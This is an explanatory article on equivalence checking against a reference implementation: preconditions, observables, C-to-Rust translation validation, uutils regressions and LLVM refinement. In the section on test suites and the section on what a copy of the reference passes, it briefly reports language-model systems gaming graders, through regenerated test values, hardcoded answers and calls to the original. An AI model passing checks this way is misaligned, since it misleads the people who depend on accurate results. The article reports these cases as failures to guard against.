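# Equivalence with a Trusted Reference Implementation as a Program Specification

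## A program as the specification for another program

A program specification defines what a program must do. It can be English prose, a set of tests, a formula in logic or another program. For example, a company moving an old C library to Rust and a developer asking a language model to speed up a slow function each already have a program that does the job. The new program is correct if it behaves as the existing one does. The existing program is called the *reference implementation*, or reference, and the new program, now often written by a language model, is called the *candidate*.

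Before comparing the two programs, whoever grades the candidate must define the observable behavior and the input domain. The *observable behavior* is the set of results the comparison considers, such as return values, printed output, files written, and the exit code. The *input domain* is the set of inputs on which the two programs must match. Two programs are *equivalent* if they show the same observable behavior on every input in the domain. An input in the domain on which they differ is a *counterexample*.

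Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, used coding agents to speed up existing functions and to prove that the results stayed the same. They state the claim as ∀x, f(x) = f′(x), which means that for every input x, the reference f and the candidate f′ return the same result. Unlike a passing test suite, this claim also covers inputs nobody thought to test.

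### A four-line example

Here is a reference in Python that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1): s += i
    return s
```

And here is a candidate that does it without the loop:

```python
def total_fast(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For n = 4 both return 10, and for n = 100 both return 5050. Induction shows that they agree on every non-negative integer. Both return 0 at n = 0. If they agree at some n, they also agree at n + 1, because the loop adds n + 1 to its previous total, and n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula's value for n + 1.

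The two programs disagree on some negative numbers. For n = −2, the loop never runs and the reference returns 0, while the formula gives (−2)(−1)/2 = 1. The programs are therefore equivalent over the non-negative integers but not over all integers. Tests on −1, 0, 1 and 10 would have missed the difference, because the programs agree on all four. The candidate can be changed to return 0 for negative n, or whoever set the task can exclude negative numbers from the domain. The right choice depends on what the function's callers need, and no checker can work that out from the two programs.

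In C, the same rewrite also fails for large n. With 32-bit signed integers, the product n(n + 1) overflows from n = 46,341 on, although the sum itself fits up to n = 65,535. Signed overflow is *undefined behavior*, meaning that the language allows any result, so the formula is unsafe on inputs in that range even though the loop is correct. When the reference itself has undefined behavior, plain equality is the wrong test. Checkers instead use a one-way relation called *refinement*, which requires every behavior of the candidate to be one that the reference allows.

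The pattern in this toy example also occurs in practice. The three largest speedups that Ye and colleagues report all come from replacing a loop that adds up terms with a closed formula.

### Written specifications and test suites

A formal specification usually has two parts, a precondition that defines the valid inputs and a postcondition that defines the correct outputs. For a sorting function, an author might require only that the output be in ascending order, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies that postcondition. The specification must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Once the specification is right, proving that a function meets it shows that the function is correct for every valid input.

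Writing correct specifications is the bottleneck. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Clever and Verina, two benchmarks whose specifications experts curated by hand, contain only 161 and 189 problems. The team instead used language models to write specifications for 3,037 programming puzzles, and accepted only those that compiled, passed fixed tests and satisfied language-model judges. Experts reviewed 300 of them and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the accompanying programs correct exposed one more. The pipeline states each postcondition in both a declarative and an executable form, and proves that the two agree. Nine of the errors passed this check because both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the puzzle.

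Strichman and Godlin observe in *Regression Verification* that describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it, and at least as complicated. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, goes further in *Specifications Don't Exist*. It argues that compilers, parsers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels have clean mathematical descriptions, but that most other software has none that anyone could write down. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF document format, where every reader program repairs malformed files in its own way. The finished specification neither matched the real readers nor settled what correct behavior ought to be. Galois also lists the existing system among the informal specifications that clients do have, which means that any change to a legacy system is by definition against specification.

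Tests are far easier to start with. The effort goes into the expected answers, because somebody has to know the right output for each input. An *oracle* is whatever judges whether an output is right, and without an automated one a person has to check each result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys attempts to automate that judgement. Tests also check only the cases they cover. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real GitHub issues, where the repository's own tests do not distinguish the faulty code from the later fix but a formal specification does.

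The gap widens when a language model is optimizing the test score. Ye and colleagues cite one system whose apparent sixfold gain came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them, and an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that an optimization harness had accepted. Better tests narrow the gap. A weak written specification leaves the same kind of gap, because a candidate program can satisfy every clause and still drop behavior that the clauses omit.

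When an existing program serves as the reference, nobody has to write a specification, and anyone can run the program on a new input to get the expected answer. Solving the oracle problem then takes only computer time. *Intent Formalization* (2026) arranges specifications on a scale from partial ones, such as tests, to complete ones, such as special-purpose languages from which a tool derives the code. A deterministic reference belongs near the complete end because it determines an answer for every input on which it runs. Ye and colleagues add that every function in an existing codebase becomes a task that already has a specification.

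A complete specification can still be wrong, because a candidate equivalent to a faulty reference has the same faults. This is a problem when the purpose of a change is to remove a fault. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three strengths of equivalence. Full equivalence requires both versions to terminate on the same inputs and return the same outputs, including those caused by old bugs. Partial equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version terminates. Conditional equivalence requires agreement only where the old version had a chosen property that marks the behavior worth keeping. Elsewhere the new version may differ, which leaves room for a bug fix. Each weaker claim is easier to prove but leaves more for a person to decide.

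### Defining the task or only illustrating it

In translation, optimization, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and decompilation (recovering source code from machine code), the reference program defines what is wanted. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, consider a Rust translation correct if every behavior it can show is also a behavior of the C program. No separate document defines correctness. If the C program prints a date in an odd format, the Rust program should too, unless someone has decided to exclude the date format from the comparison.

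Other tasks start from a description. In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question in English and writes a database query that answers it. In hardware design, a model may receive a paragraph about a circuit and write the circuit in a hardware description language. Benchmarks for these tasks also compare the candidate with a stored program, but that program is a *reference solution*, one accepted answer to a task stated in other terms. For example, the question "Which customers ordered in March?" does not specify whether the query should list each customer once or once for every order. Similarly, a description of a counter circuit may not specify the output before the first reset.

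When the reference program defines the task, a genuine counterexample within the domain is a fault in the candidate. If the reference only illustrates an informal description, a mismatch may come from a fault in the candidate, the reference or the description, or there may be no fault at all. A match is weaker evidence in this case, because it shows only that the candidate shares one person's reading of the description. Muehlboeck and Henzinger also work from an informal description, running two programs written to it side by side and treating each as an implicit specification of the other. Some graders avoid the problem, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored new specifications with tests and judges despite having expert-reviewed references, so as not to reject a correct specification for being phrased differently.

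### Why a copy of the reference passes

Every program is equivalent to itself, so if candidates were graded only on equivalence, a renamed copy of the reference would be the best answer, and a checker would be right to accept it. Each task therefore adds a second requirement, which gives the task its purpose.

Each task requires something besides equivalence. A translation must be in another language, but that is not enough, because a Rust program can call the C original and return its answer. When Ye and colleagues had agents port programs into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, they barred the ports from calling the original in any form and audited the results for such calls and for hardcoded answers. In optimization, the candidate must run faster, so the task is to minimize running time subject to f = f′. In refactoring and decompilation, people must find the new code easier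 to read or maintain. A decompiler that wrapped the original machine code in a single block of source would preserve its behavior but be useless. In text-to-SQL and in hardware written from a description, the candidate's author must work without seeing the reference solution.

These demands are often harder to measure than equivalence. A proof that f = f′ doesn't show which program is faster, so speed has to be measured by timing, which is noisy. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which timing 500 pairs of identical programs showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12 times, with the top 5% reaching 1.91 times. An unchanged copy could therefore be counted as an optimization. Their own harness runs each pair nine times in alternating order. Readability has no comparable measurement.

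### Five techniques for comparing programs

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Every checker therefore has limitations, which differ among the techniques below.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes or, when there are two programs, for differing results. Many fuzzers track which code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reached new code. A fuzzer would find n = −2 in the example above almost at once, but even a million matching runs would not prove that the programs agree on an untested input.

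A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a logical formula over numbers, bits and arrays can be made true. To compare two programs, a tool translates both into formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which their results differ. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists establishes equivalence for whatever the formulas cover. The solver may also run out of time before finding either.

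Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values. At each branch, it records the condition for taking each side. A solver then finds an input for each path or shows that no input follows it. The number of paths grows very fast with loops and branches, and even faster when analyzing two programs.

Model checking explores all the states a program can reach and checks a stated property in each. For ordinary software, model checking is usually *bounded*, which means that every loop is unrolled a fixed number of times. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, turns the unrolled program into one formula and looks for a run that breaks an assertion. For equivalence, the assertion is that the two programs' results are equal. CBMC can also check whether any loop could run past the bound, and if none could, the result covers every run.

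A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks a formal proof step by step. The induction in the example above could be written in one, and its result holds for every n. Since the assistant checks each step, it does not matter who wrote the proof, and Kim and colleagues rely on this when they have AI agents write the proofs. The labor of writing proofs has limited the use of these tools. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that researchers have used them to verify an operating system kernel and a C compiler, while engineers in industry seldom use them, even for medical devices and aircraft.

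### From compiler testing to regression verification

Testers have long compared programs with one another, and the practice became a distinct method through work on compilers. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how a team at the computer maker DIGITAL compiled the same generated C program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreement. One compiler failed on a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another crashed on the constant 1E1000. Not every difference was a bug, because the C standard leaves many choices to the compiler, so the team reran each suspicious program with added checks and discarded those that broke the standard's rules. McKeeman also noted that the method suits cases where a new program must duplicate an old one that its owner is retiring.

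In the same year, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman's *Translation Validation* replaced the comparison of runs with proof. It proposed checking each compilation separately, because a proof that a compiler always produces correct code has to be redone whenever the compiler changes. An analyzer takes the source program and the compiled one and produces either a proof that the compiled program refines the source or a counterexample. A second, much simpler program checks the proof. The compiler itself can be arbitrarily complicated.

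Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, showed that this works on a compiler in everyday use. His tool used symbolic evaluation and a constraint solver to compare the program before and after each pass of the GNU C compiler, on inputs as large as the Linux kernel. It slowed compilation by a factor of four, and it raised false alarms in about a tenth of the functions for some optimizations. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, later applied the idea to LLVM, the framework behind many current compilers, using the solver-based tool Alive, the predecessor of Alive2.

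In the mid-2000s, Strichman and Godlin extended the idea from compilers to the changes programmers make. Developers already practice regression testing, in which they run a new version on old inputs and look for changed outputs. Strichman and Godlin proposed *regression verification*, which proves that the outputs are the same. Their prototype merged two versions of a C program into one and checked it with CBMC. Where a function had not changed, the prototype replaced both copies with a stand-in, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so the work depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the program. *Regression verification*, their later journal article, gives three reasons why proving equivalence should be easier in practice than proving a program correct: nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into parts, and the claim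 that both versions are in matching states is usually enough to carry a proof through loops and recursion.

Two of those reasons weaken when a language model writes the candidate. Splitting the problem and matching states both depend on the programs resembling each other, and a model that translates C into idiomatic Rust may restructure the code freely. Kim and colleagues give this as their reason for having AI agents construct the proofs, whereas earlier validators could follow patterns of change known in advance.

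## Choosing the reference and deciding which of its behavior counts

To check that f and f′ agree on every input, someone must decide which inputs and observable behavior count, which build of which program serves as f, and what the candidate f′ should do where f is wrong. Two graders who make these decisions differently can examine the same pair of programs and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

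### Whether the reference runs and repeats itself

The reference has to work in the grading environment. Ye and colleagues took 40 existing programs from a benchmark that declares 39,857 tests for them, but the original programs passed only 18,642 of those tests in the grading environment. They scored their Lean ports only on those 18,642. A port that fails one of the other tests may be behaving just as the original does on that test.

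Stored outputs need the same check. AdaTrans, a system that translates C to Rust with a language model, revises its Rust until it produces the expected outputs recorded for a programming puzzle. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, also ran the C programs. For 7 of the 100 puzzles whose translations compiled, the C did not produce the recorded outputs, so no translation could match both. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates translators for TRACTOR, a US defense research program on moving C code to Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the laboratory uses to prevent this mismatch. The tool runs the C programs whenever someone proposes a change to the test collection and checks that they produce the recorded outputs.

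The reference must also give consistent results. This is harder in C than in most languages, because the same source can give different results under different compilers or settings. Hassnain counted a difference against a translation only on inputs where the C program gave identical results at three optimization levels and with `char` treated as either signed or unsigned, a choice C leaves to the platform. The program also had to run cleanly under the error detectors of two compilers, GCC and Clang. Hassnain dropped one mismatch in a decoding library because it depended on whether `char` was signed.

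Okhravi and colleagues settle the matter the other way. Their rule is that "C means what LLVM does": the reference is the binary that one compiler builds on the evaluation machine, and its output is right even where another compiler's output would differ. That rule supplies an answer on more inputs, but some of those answers are accidents of one build, and a translator working from the source code could not have predicted them. (The laboratory's automatic score leaves out the inputs known to trigger undefined behavior, where such accidents are most common.)

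Clocks, random seeds and the order in which threads run can also change a program's output between runs. An easy precaution is to run the reference twice on the same input and compare the outputs. Wherever they differ, someone must fix the seed, set the clock or mask the field before comparing another implementation with the reference.

A program can run without being trusted as a reference. Here, an owner trusts a reference if she would keep its answer when the two programs disagree. Sometimes nobody would keep it. For example, Kim and colleagues removed two C programs from their benchmark because some branches lacked a return statement, which left no sensible answer to preserve.

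### The inputs on which the reference counts

To limit the claim to some inputs, the grader adds a condition P, the *precondition*:

∀x, P(x) → f(x) = f′(x)

On inputs that fail P, the candidate may do anything. For the sum in the first section, P(n) is n ≥ 0.

Ye and colleagues point out that a candidate proved only under P can still replace the reference everywhere, if a guard checks P first:

```python
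def total_guarded(n):
    if n >= 0: return n * (n + 1) // 2
    return total(n)
```

This function equals the reference on all integers and needs one comparison per call. If every caller already guarantees n ≥ 0, the developer can leave out the guard, and the same proof covers the formula alone.

When P is missing, a checker will try inputs that no caller would pass. Many C functions take a pointer to an array and the array's length as separate arguments, and C does not check that they match. Given an array of three numbers and a length of ten, a C function that sums the array reads past its end, while a Rust translation stops with a *panic*, a controlled crash. The checker reports a difference, though only the input is wrong.

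Kim and colleagues measured how often invalid inputs cause false alarms. They ran VERT, an earlier checker for C-to-Rust translations, on translations that they had also tried to prove correct. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations they had proved correct. All 120 were false alarms, and 65 of them came from invalid inputs, such as a length unrelated to the array's actual size. A correct precondition would have eliminated those 65.

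Their own tool treats an array and its length as one value, a list, and builds the C and Rust arguments from that list, so the length always matches the array. The user can then restrict each argument by choosing from a short menu. For example, an integer can be nonzero, non-negative or positive, a list can be nonempty or contain only positive numbers, and a string can consist only of decimal digits. The team chose these restrictions by hand for all 519 programs in its study. This is a small amount of specification writing, and an error in it affects the verdict as much as an error in the checker would.

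People also disagree about which behavior should count. Hassnain excluded inputs that break a condition stated in the original's name, comments or documentation. One translator's fuzzer counted differences on numeric ranges whose minimum exceeded their maximum, but Hassnain did not. An author of the re-test relabeled 12 cases without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels differed on whether two of the cases should count, in one of them because of a precondition.

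A precondition can also be too narrow, and this error is harder to notice because the excluded inputs never raise an alarm. Syzygy, another language-model translator, produced a Rust version of the C compression program Zopfli. Its developers reported that the translation passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. On an empty input, however, the C program writes a final block and the Rust program writes nothing. The random generator's lower limit excluded empty files, although nobody had decided that they were outside the domain. In the extreme case, a P that no input satisfies makes the formula true for every pair of programs.

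It helps to write down what guarantees each clause of P: the type system, a check in the calling code, or a sentence in the documentation. A clause with no such guarantee was usually added to make the candidate pass.

### What the comparison looks at

The four graders below compare an original program, in C or another language, with a translation, but they differ in which behavior they treat as observable.

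| Grader | What it compares | Where it tolerates a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Okhravi and colleagues | Standard output, standard error, return code, files created, changed or deleted, and the state a library hands back | A test can give a text pattern instead of exact text, for example for floating-point numbers |
| Ye and colleagues | Exit status, output bytes, effects on files, and whether the program timed out | A declared tolerance, only for output that cannot be made stable |
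| Hassnain | Return values, standard output, standard error, exit code, written files, and a library's sequence of results and callbacks | Floating-point results within one part in a million for four of the systems; a difference only in standard error is not a defect |
| Kim and colleagues | The return value and the contents of memory that the arguments point to | Any value where the compiled C yields an undefined one |

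Which behavior counts depends partly on who uses the program. In TRACTOR, a translated executable can have its functions organized in any way, since users see only its input and output. A translated library must keep the function names and signatures of the C original, because other programs call those functions directly.

Leaving a behavior out of the comparison can hide a real fault. The C library libcsv, which reads comma-separated files, calls a user-supplied function once for each field. With one option on, it passes a null pointer for an empty field and an empty string for a field that contains only a pair of quotation marks, so the user can tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. Hassnain found that a GPT-4o translation had lost this distinction. The per-function check in the system that produced the translation replaces such callbacks with stubs, so it cannot detect the loss.

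The requirement to match the reference often excludes error messages. uutils, a project to rewrite GNU coreutils (the basic Linux commands such as `ls`, `cp` and `date`) in Rust, aims to match GNU's standard output and error code exactly. It also lists "better error messages" among its goals, so the wording of errors is outside the comparison. Most users will benefit, but a script that searches the error text for a particular phrase will break if that phrase changes.

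Numerical tolerances also need care because they add up. If a developer rewrites a function ten times, and each version stays within a millionth of the one before, the last may be ten millionths away from the original. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the original reference rather than the previous version.

Comparing results misses some faults, no matter how many results are compared. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) describes one in the uutils version of `mv`, the command that moves files. When `mv` copies a file's security attributes to another disk, it looks up the file by name several times. A local attacker with write access to the directory can swap files between lookups, leaving the destination with an inconsistent mix of attributes. If nobody interferes, the final files are correct.

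Ubuntu, the Linux distribution that adopted the Rust commands, found such problems by reading the code. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* describes how the company commissioned an outside audit after an internal review raised serious concerns. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reports that the auditors found 113 issues, 44 of which received public vulnerability numbers, and that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of races like this one. The project has since fixed those races, and Holwerda (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, reports that Ubuntu 26.10 uses the Rust versions of all three. A grader who cares about such attacks has to count the sequence of system calls as observable or leave the attacks to a separate review.

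### Reading a number

Most decisions about inputs and observables look simple until a particular line of code forces them. One such line reads a number from the command line. In C it might be

```c
long n = strtol(argv[1], NULL, 10);
```

and a natural Rust translation is

```rust
let n: i64 = args[1].parse().unwrap();
```

The C function skips leading spaces, reads digits up to the first non-digit, and ignores the rest. Rust's `parse` succeeds only if the whole text is a number, and `unwrap` panics if `parse` fails.

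| Argument | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12 | 12 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | panic |
| `"3.14"` | 3 | panic |
| `"12abc"` | 12 | panic |
| `"abc"` | 0 | panic |

Hassnain found this pattern throughout the output of ACTOR, a system that translated the TRACTOR test programs. The re-test covered 149 translations and found 57 defects in 36 of them. About half of the defects were differences in how the programs read numbers. ACTOR had counted 26 of the 36 as correct because they passed the benchmark's hidden tests, and 14 of those 26 differed from the C only in how they read numbers.

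Whether those 14 translations are wrong depends on P. All of them are equivalent to the C if the domain contains only plain decimal integers, but none is if it allows any text at all that a user might type. The Rust behavior has some merit, since a program that silently reads 3.14 as 3 may be hiding a user's mistake. But leading spaces are not a mistake. On macOS, for instance, the line-counting command `wc` pads its result with spaces, and a script may well pass that result straight to another program. Matching the C takes only a short function that skips the spaces and reads the leading digits, so excluding these inputs is hard to justify.

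The boundary depends on which C function the reference calls. When a number is too large to store, `strtol` returns the largest value of its type, and the candidate can match that. `atoi` has undefined behavior on such a number, so Hassnain excluded a case where the C code passed it an out-of-range number.

### Running out of memory

A function's behavior can also depend on something other than its arguments, such as whether memory is available. A C function creates a buffer by calling `calloc` and storing the pointer. If no memory is available, `calloc` returns NULL, the function still returns, and the caller can test the pointer. The Rust translation creates the buffer with `vec!`, which panics when allocation fails, so the caller never gets control back.

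This caused two of the three genuine faults that Kim and colleagues found in 519 translations. They note that the translation, strictly speaking, does not preserve the behavior of the C program, but that an owner may want to accept it because `vec!` is the normal way to allocate memory in Rust and allocation rarely fails in practice. For such an owner, they suggest changing the model of the allocation functions so that allocation never fails.

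That change amounts to adding "and memory is available" to P. The input domain includes the state of the machine as well as the arguments, so a grader who writes conditions only on the arguments has not addressed a full disk, a missing network or exhausted memory. The extra condition matters little for a command that a person runs at a terminal, since the command would have failed either way. But if a server tests for NULL so that it can refuse one request and carry on with the others, the condition excludes that behavior from the comparison.

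### When the reference is wrong

All this assumes that the reference's answer is the one to keep. Hassnain's re-test counted 160 defects in the translations it examined, and in 12 of them the Rust matched a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C. One was in a small string-buffer library, where the translated function was correct but the C function was not. Three of the nine defective AdaTrans translations matched the recorded outputs. Hassnain counted all 12 because each system was described as preserving the behavior of its C program, and these translations did not. A grader who took the recorded outputs as the specification would have marked the C wrong instead.

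One argument for matching the reference's faults too, known as *bug-for-bug compatibility*, is that callers may rely on them. Once enough people use a program, some of them come to depend on whatever it does, including behavior that its documentation never promised. Programmers often call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. A caller may have worked around a bug years ago, and fixing the bug would now break the workaround. The GNU maintainers' page *coreutils gotchas* lists commands whose confusing defaults they keep for backward compatibility. Matching the faults also makes checking easier to automate. A machine can check whether the new program does the same as the old one, but if the new program is meant to do what the old one should have done, a person has to judge every mismatch.

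One argument for matching the reference's intended behavior is that an organization moving C code to Rust to get rid of memory errors does not want to reproduce those errors. There are also faults that no user or program plausibly depends on. The third genuine fault that Kim and colleagues found was in a function that stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program processes only the first three characters. The Rust version also truncates the length, but then goes through the whole string and panics. Neither behavior can be what anyone wanted, though the panic is arguably better.

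The same dispute has followed uutils, whose stated policy is that differences with GNU are bugs. In *fix uniq -c*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, ck (2025) called the rewrite a waste of time under that policy. Another reader replied that nobody would consider replacing the old commands with incompatible ones, and that changes could come later. The reply seems right to me about the order, at least for software with many unknown callers, because a rewrite that also changes behavior gives its users two possible causes for every new failure.

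Four courses are open to a grader who knows that the reference has faults.

*Matching everything* means that the candidate reproduces the reference's faults, and the owner fixes them later as separate changes. The grader doesn't have to judge individual cases, but the new code can look odd. Okhravi and colleagues show a translated program that spells out the digits of π where a Rust programmer would use the standard constant. Rust's style checker flags such lines, and a comment above this one explains that the output has to match the C program's byte for byte.

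One option is to repair the reference first. Someone corrects the C program, checks that the new version differs from the old one only where intended, and then uses it as f. The comparison stays exact, and the correction is recorded separately from the translation. If the string-buffer library had been repaired this way, the correct Rust function would have passed. Repairing the reference requires people who can still build and change the old code, and it takes up their time on a program that will soon be replaced.

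The specification should list the agreed departures from the reference. On a set of disputed inputs, the candidate must follow a stated new rule, and on all other inputs it must match the reference. uutils' *Extensions over GNU* is a public list of this kind. It includes a progress bar for some commands and a third way of writing short options, `ls -w=80`, which GNU does not support. Even an addition like that is a departure under strict equality, because GNU's rejection of the syntax is also observable behavior. A later copy of the list records that GNU `env` accepts an empty variable name and the uutils version does not. Each entry is a small specification that needs as much care as any other, but there are few entries and anyone can review them.

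*Drop the disputed inputs.* The grader adds "and x is not in D" to the precondition. This takes the least work, but it leaves the candidate free to do anything on D, including something worse than the original fault. It is also the easiest option to abuse, since a grader can add exclusions after seeing which inputs the candidate fails. Hassnain acknowledges adding three of the five exclusion rules while sorting the results. One of the three wrongly removed a number-parsing defect, which the second labeling caught and a new run confirmed. Writing down the exclusions before the first comparison avoids most of these problems.

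### The price of a looser comparison

The last two options, like tolerances and preconditions, replace equality with something weaker. Ye and colleagues write the general form as ∀x, R(f(x), f′(x)), where R is the relation the grader accepts between the two results, such as a bound on the relative error. R can also ignore the order of independent operations, or how a program groups its output before writing it. They warn that any R weaker than equality is a partial specification, which can allow dropped behavior just as an incomplete written specification can, and they advise deriving R from what the callers observe.

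The GNU command `date -r file` prints the time the file was last modified. The uutils version in Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, dropped this behavior. It accepted the `-r` option but printed the current time because, as OSTechNix explains, its developers had not connected the option to any code.

Ubuntu's script for automatic updates uses this command to find out how long ago the last update ran. Rainer-Harbach (2025), in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, reported that the elapsed time always came out as zero and automatic updates never ran. Manual updates still worked. It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System* adds that the person who first reported the fault discovered it when his daily backups stopped, because every old backup appeared to date from the current day. Neither the update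 script nor the backup script printed an error.

Nobody at uutils had decided to drop the option, and the project's policy treated the difference as a bug. But a grader who had left `date -r` out of the domain as a rarely used feature would have accepted the same program. The bug was worse because it was silent. If the command had rejected the option, both scripts could have reported an error. Okhravi and colleagues likewise rank a silent change of behavior as the worst way for a translator to handle undefined behavior in C, below keeping the fault or stopping with an error.

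A year later, uutils passes about 95% of GNU's tests, according to Phoronix's *Rust Coreutils 0.12 Released With Fixes Sought By Ubuntu*. The release notes reprinted there describe the small divergences fixed in the new version as "exactly what breaks a script that has worked for twenty years."

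## Refinement where the reference has undefined behavior

A grader who sets a tolerance or a precondition chooses to accept something weaker than equality. When the reference is a C program, the C standard already determines part of that choice, because it places no requirements on what certain operations do. Compilers constantly use that freedom.

The problem arises even when adding two `int` variables, an example that Lopes and Regehr follow through a compiler in *Alive2 Part 1*. The C standard guarantees the correct sum only if it fits the compiler's range for `int`, which may be as small as −32,767 to 32,767. The compiler then translates the C into LLVM's intermediate representation (LLVM IR), where LLVM does most of its optimizing and the range is typically −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. On an ARM or x86 processor, the addition has a result for every pair of inputs, because a sum that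 is too large wraps around to a negative number.

Each step defines the addition on more inputs than the last, so a checker that required equality would reject correct compilations. The steps are legal only in this order, because a compiler that replaced a wrapping addition with one that is undefined when the sum exceeds 32,767 would break working programs.

### Undefined behavior, poison and undef

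In C, operations with *undefined behavior* include signed overflow, reading past the end of an array, reading a variable before setting it, and dividing by zero. After any of them, the program may return any number, crash, or continue normally. Compilers may assume that a program never does these things and can delete any code that would matter only if it did.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool that checks LLVM's optimizations with an SMT solver, separates immediate undefined behavior in LLVM IR from deferred undefined behavior. Dividing by zero and dereferencing a null pointer are immediate, because common processors stop the program at such operations. Many other erroneous operations produce a special value and let the program continue, and undefined behavior occurs only if the program later depends on that value.

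*Poison* is the stronger of LLVM's two special values. An addition marked no-overflow produces poison if it overflows. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 or more places also produces poison, since ARM and x86 give different results for such a shift. Arithmetic on poison gives poison, and a branch that depends on poison is immediate undefined behavior.

The delay lets a compiler compute something before it knows whether the program will need it. Suppose a loop computes n + 1 on every pass, and the compiler wants to compute it once, before the loop. If the loop never runs, the original program never performs the addition. If overflow were immediate undefined behavior, moving the addition could introduce undefined behavior into a correct program. With poison, the early addition at worst produces a poison value that the program never uses.

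*Undef* stands for any value of its type, possibly a different one each time the program uses it. LLVM uses it mainly for memory that a program reads before writing. Undef does not spread the way poison does. For example, `undef & 1` is either 0 or 1, while `poison & 1` is poison.

As *Alive2 Part 3* explains, a compiler can always replace x + x with a left shift of x by one place, but the opposite replacement is not generally safe. If x is undef, its two uses in the sum may have different values, so the sum may be odd, whereas the shifted value is always even. A checker must therefore consider 2³² + 2 possible values for a 32-bit argument, counting undef and poison. LLVM's `freeze` instruction turns either special value into an arbitrary ordinary value that stays fixed from then on.

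A checker can apply rules like these only after people agree on them. LLVM's reference document was vague about what happens when poison reaches `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values as C's `?:` does. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found several in use in different parts of the compiler. As a result, the compiler mistranslated programs, and LLVM's developers had to agree on one meaning before anyone could correct the code.

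### The definition and its direction

Write B(f, x) for the set of behaviors that the language allows program f on input x. The candidate f′ *refines* the reference f if

∀x, B(f′, x) ⊆ B(f, x)

Kim and colleagues define a behavior as a trace, which records the program's exchanges with the outside world and ends with the value it returns. An operation with undefined behavior contributes every possible trace, so on an input that triggers one, B(f, x) includes all the behaviors of any candidate. If both programs are deterministic and neither has undefined behavior, each set contains a single behavior, so inclusion means equality and refinement is as strict as equivalence.

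For LLVM's special values, the rules that Lopes and colleagues check come to this:

| The reference produces | The candidate may produce |
|---|---|
| Immediate undefined behavior | Anything |
| Poison | Any value, including undef or poison |
| Undef | Any ordinary value, or undef |
| An ordinary value | The same value |

Similar rules apply to what the two programs leave in memory.

The relation runs one way, and a checker gives a misleading answer if someone hands it the programs in the wrong order. Lopes and Regehr give a small example. One function divides x by y. The other returns 8888 when y is zero and otherwise divides. The second refines the first, because division by zero has undefined behavior and 8888 is as good a result as any. The first does not refine the second, because at y = 0 it replaces a definite answer with undefined behavior. Their tool, Alive2, has an option that runs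 the check in both directions, and for the reverse it reports "Source is more defined than target". (Alive2 calls the reference the source and the candidate the target, so the names change places when the direction does.)

### An 8-bit example

A programmer might write `x + 1 > x` as a test for overflow, and a compiler may reduce it to `true`. Signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, make the case small enough to check by hand. C performs arithmetic on 8-bit variables in the wider type `int`, so the example is in LLVM IR:

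```llvm
define i1 @reference(i8 %x) {
  %y = add nsw i8 %x, 1
  %r = icmp sgt i8 %y, %x
  ret i1 %r
}

define i1 @candidate(i8 %x) {
  ret i1 true
}
```

The types `i8` and `i1` are an 8-bit integer and a truth value, and `icmp sgt` asks whether one signed number is greater than another. The mark `nsw` means "no signed wrap", and it makes the addition produce poison on overflow. Without the mark, the addition wraps. These are the results of all three versions:

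| x | `x + 1 > x`, with `nsw` | `x + 1 > x`, wrapping | `true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | true | true | true |
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 126 | true | true | true |
| 127 | poison | false | true |

The two programs agree on all 255 inputs other than x = 127. For x = 127, the `nsw` addition overflows and produces poison, so the comparison is poison too. Any result refines poison, so the candidate's `true` is correct.

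If the reference uses wrapping addition, 127 + 1 is −128, so the comparison −128 > 127 has a well-defined result, false. The candidate returns true, so the change is wrong. A checker that overlooked the `nsw` mark would treat the addition as wrapping and report a fault in a correct optimization.

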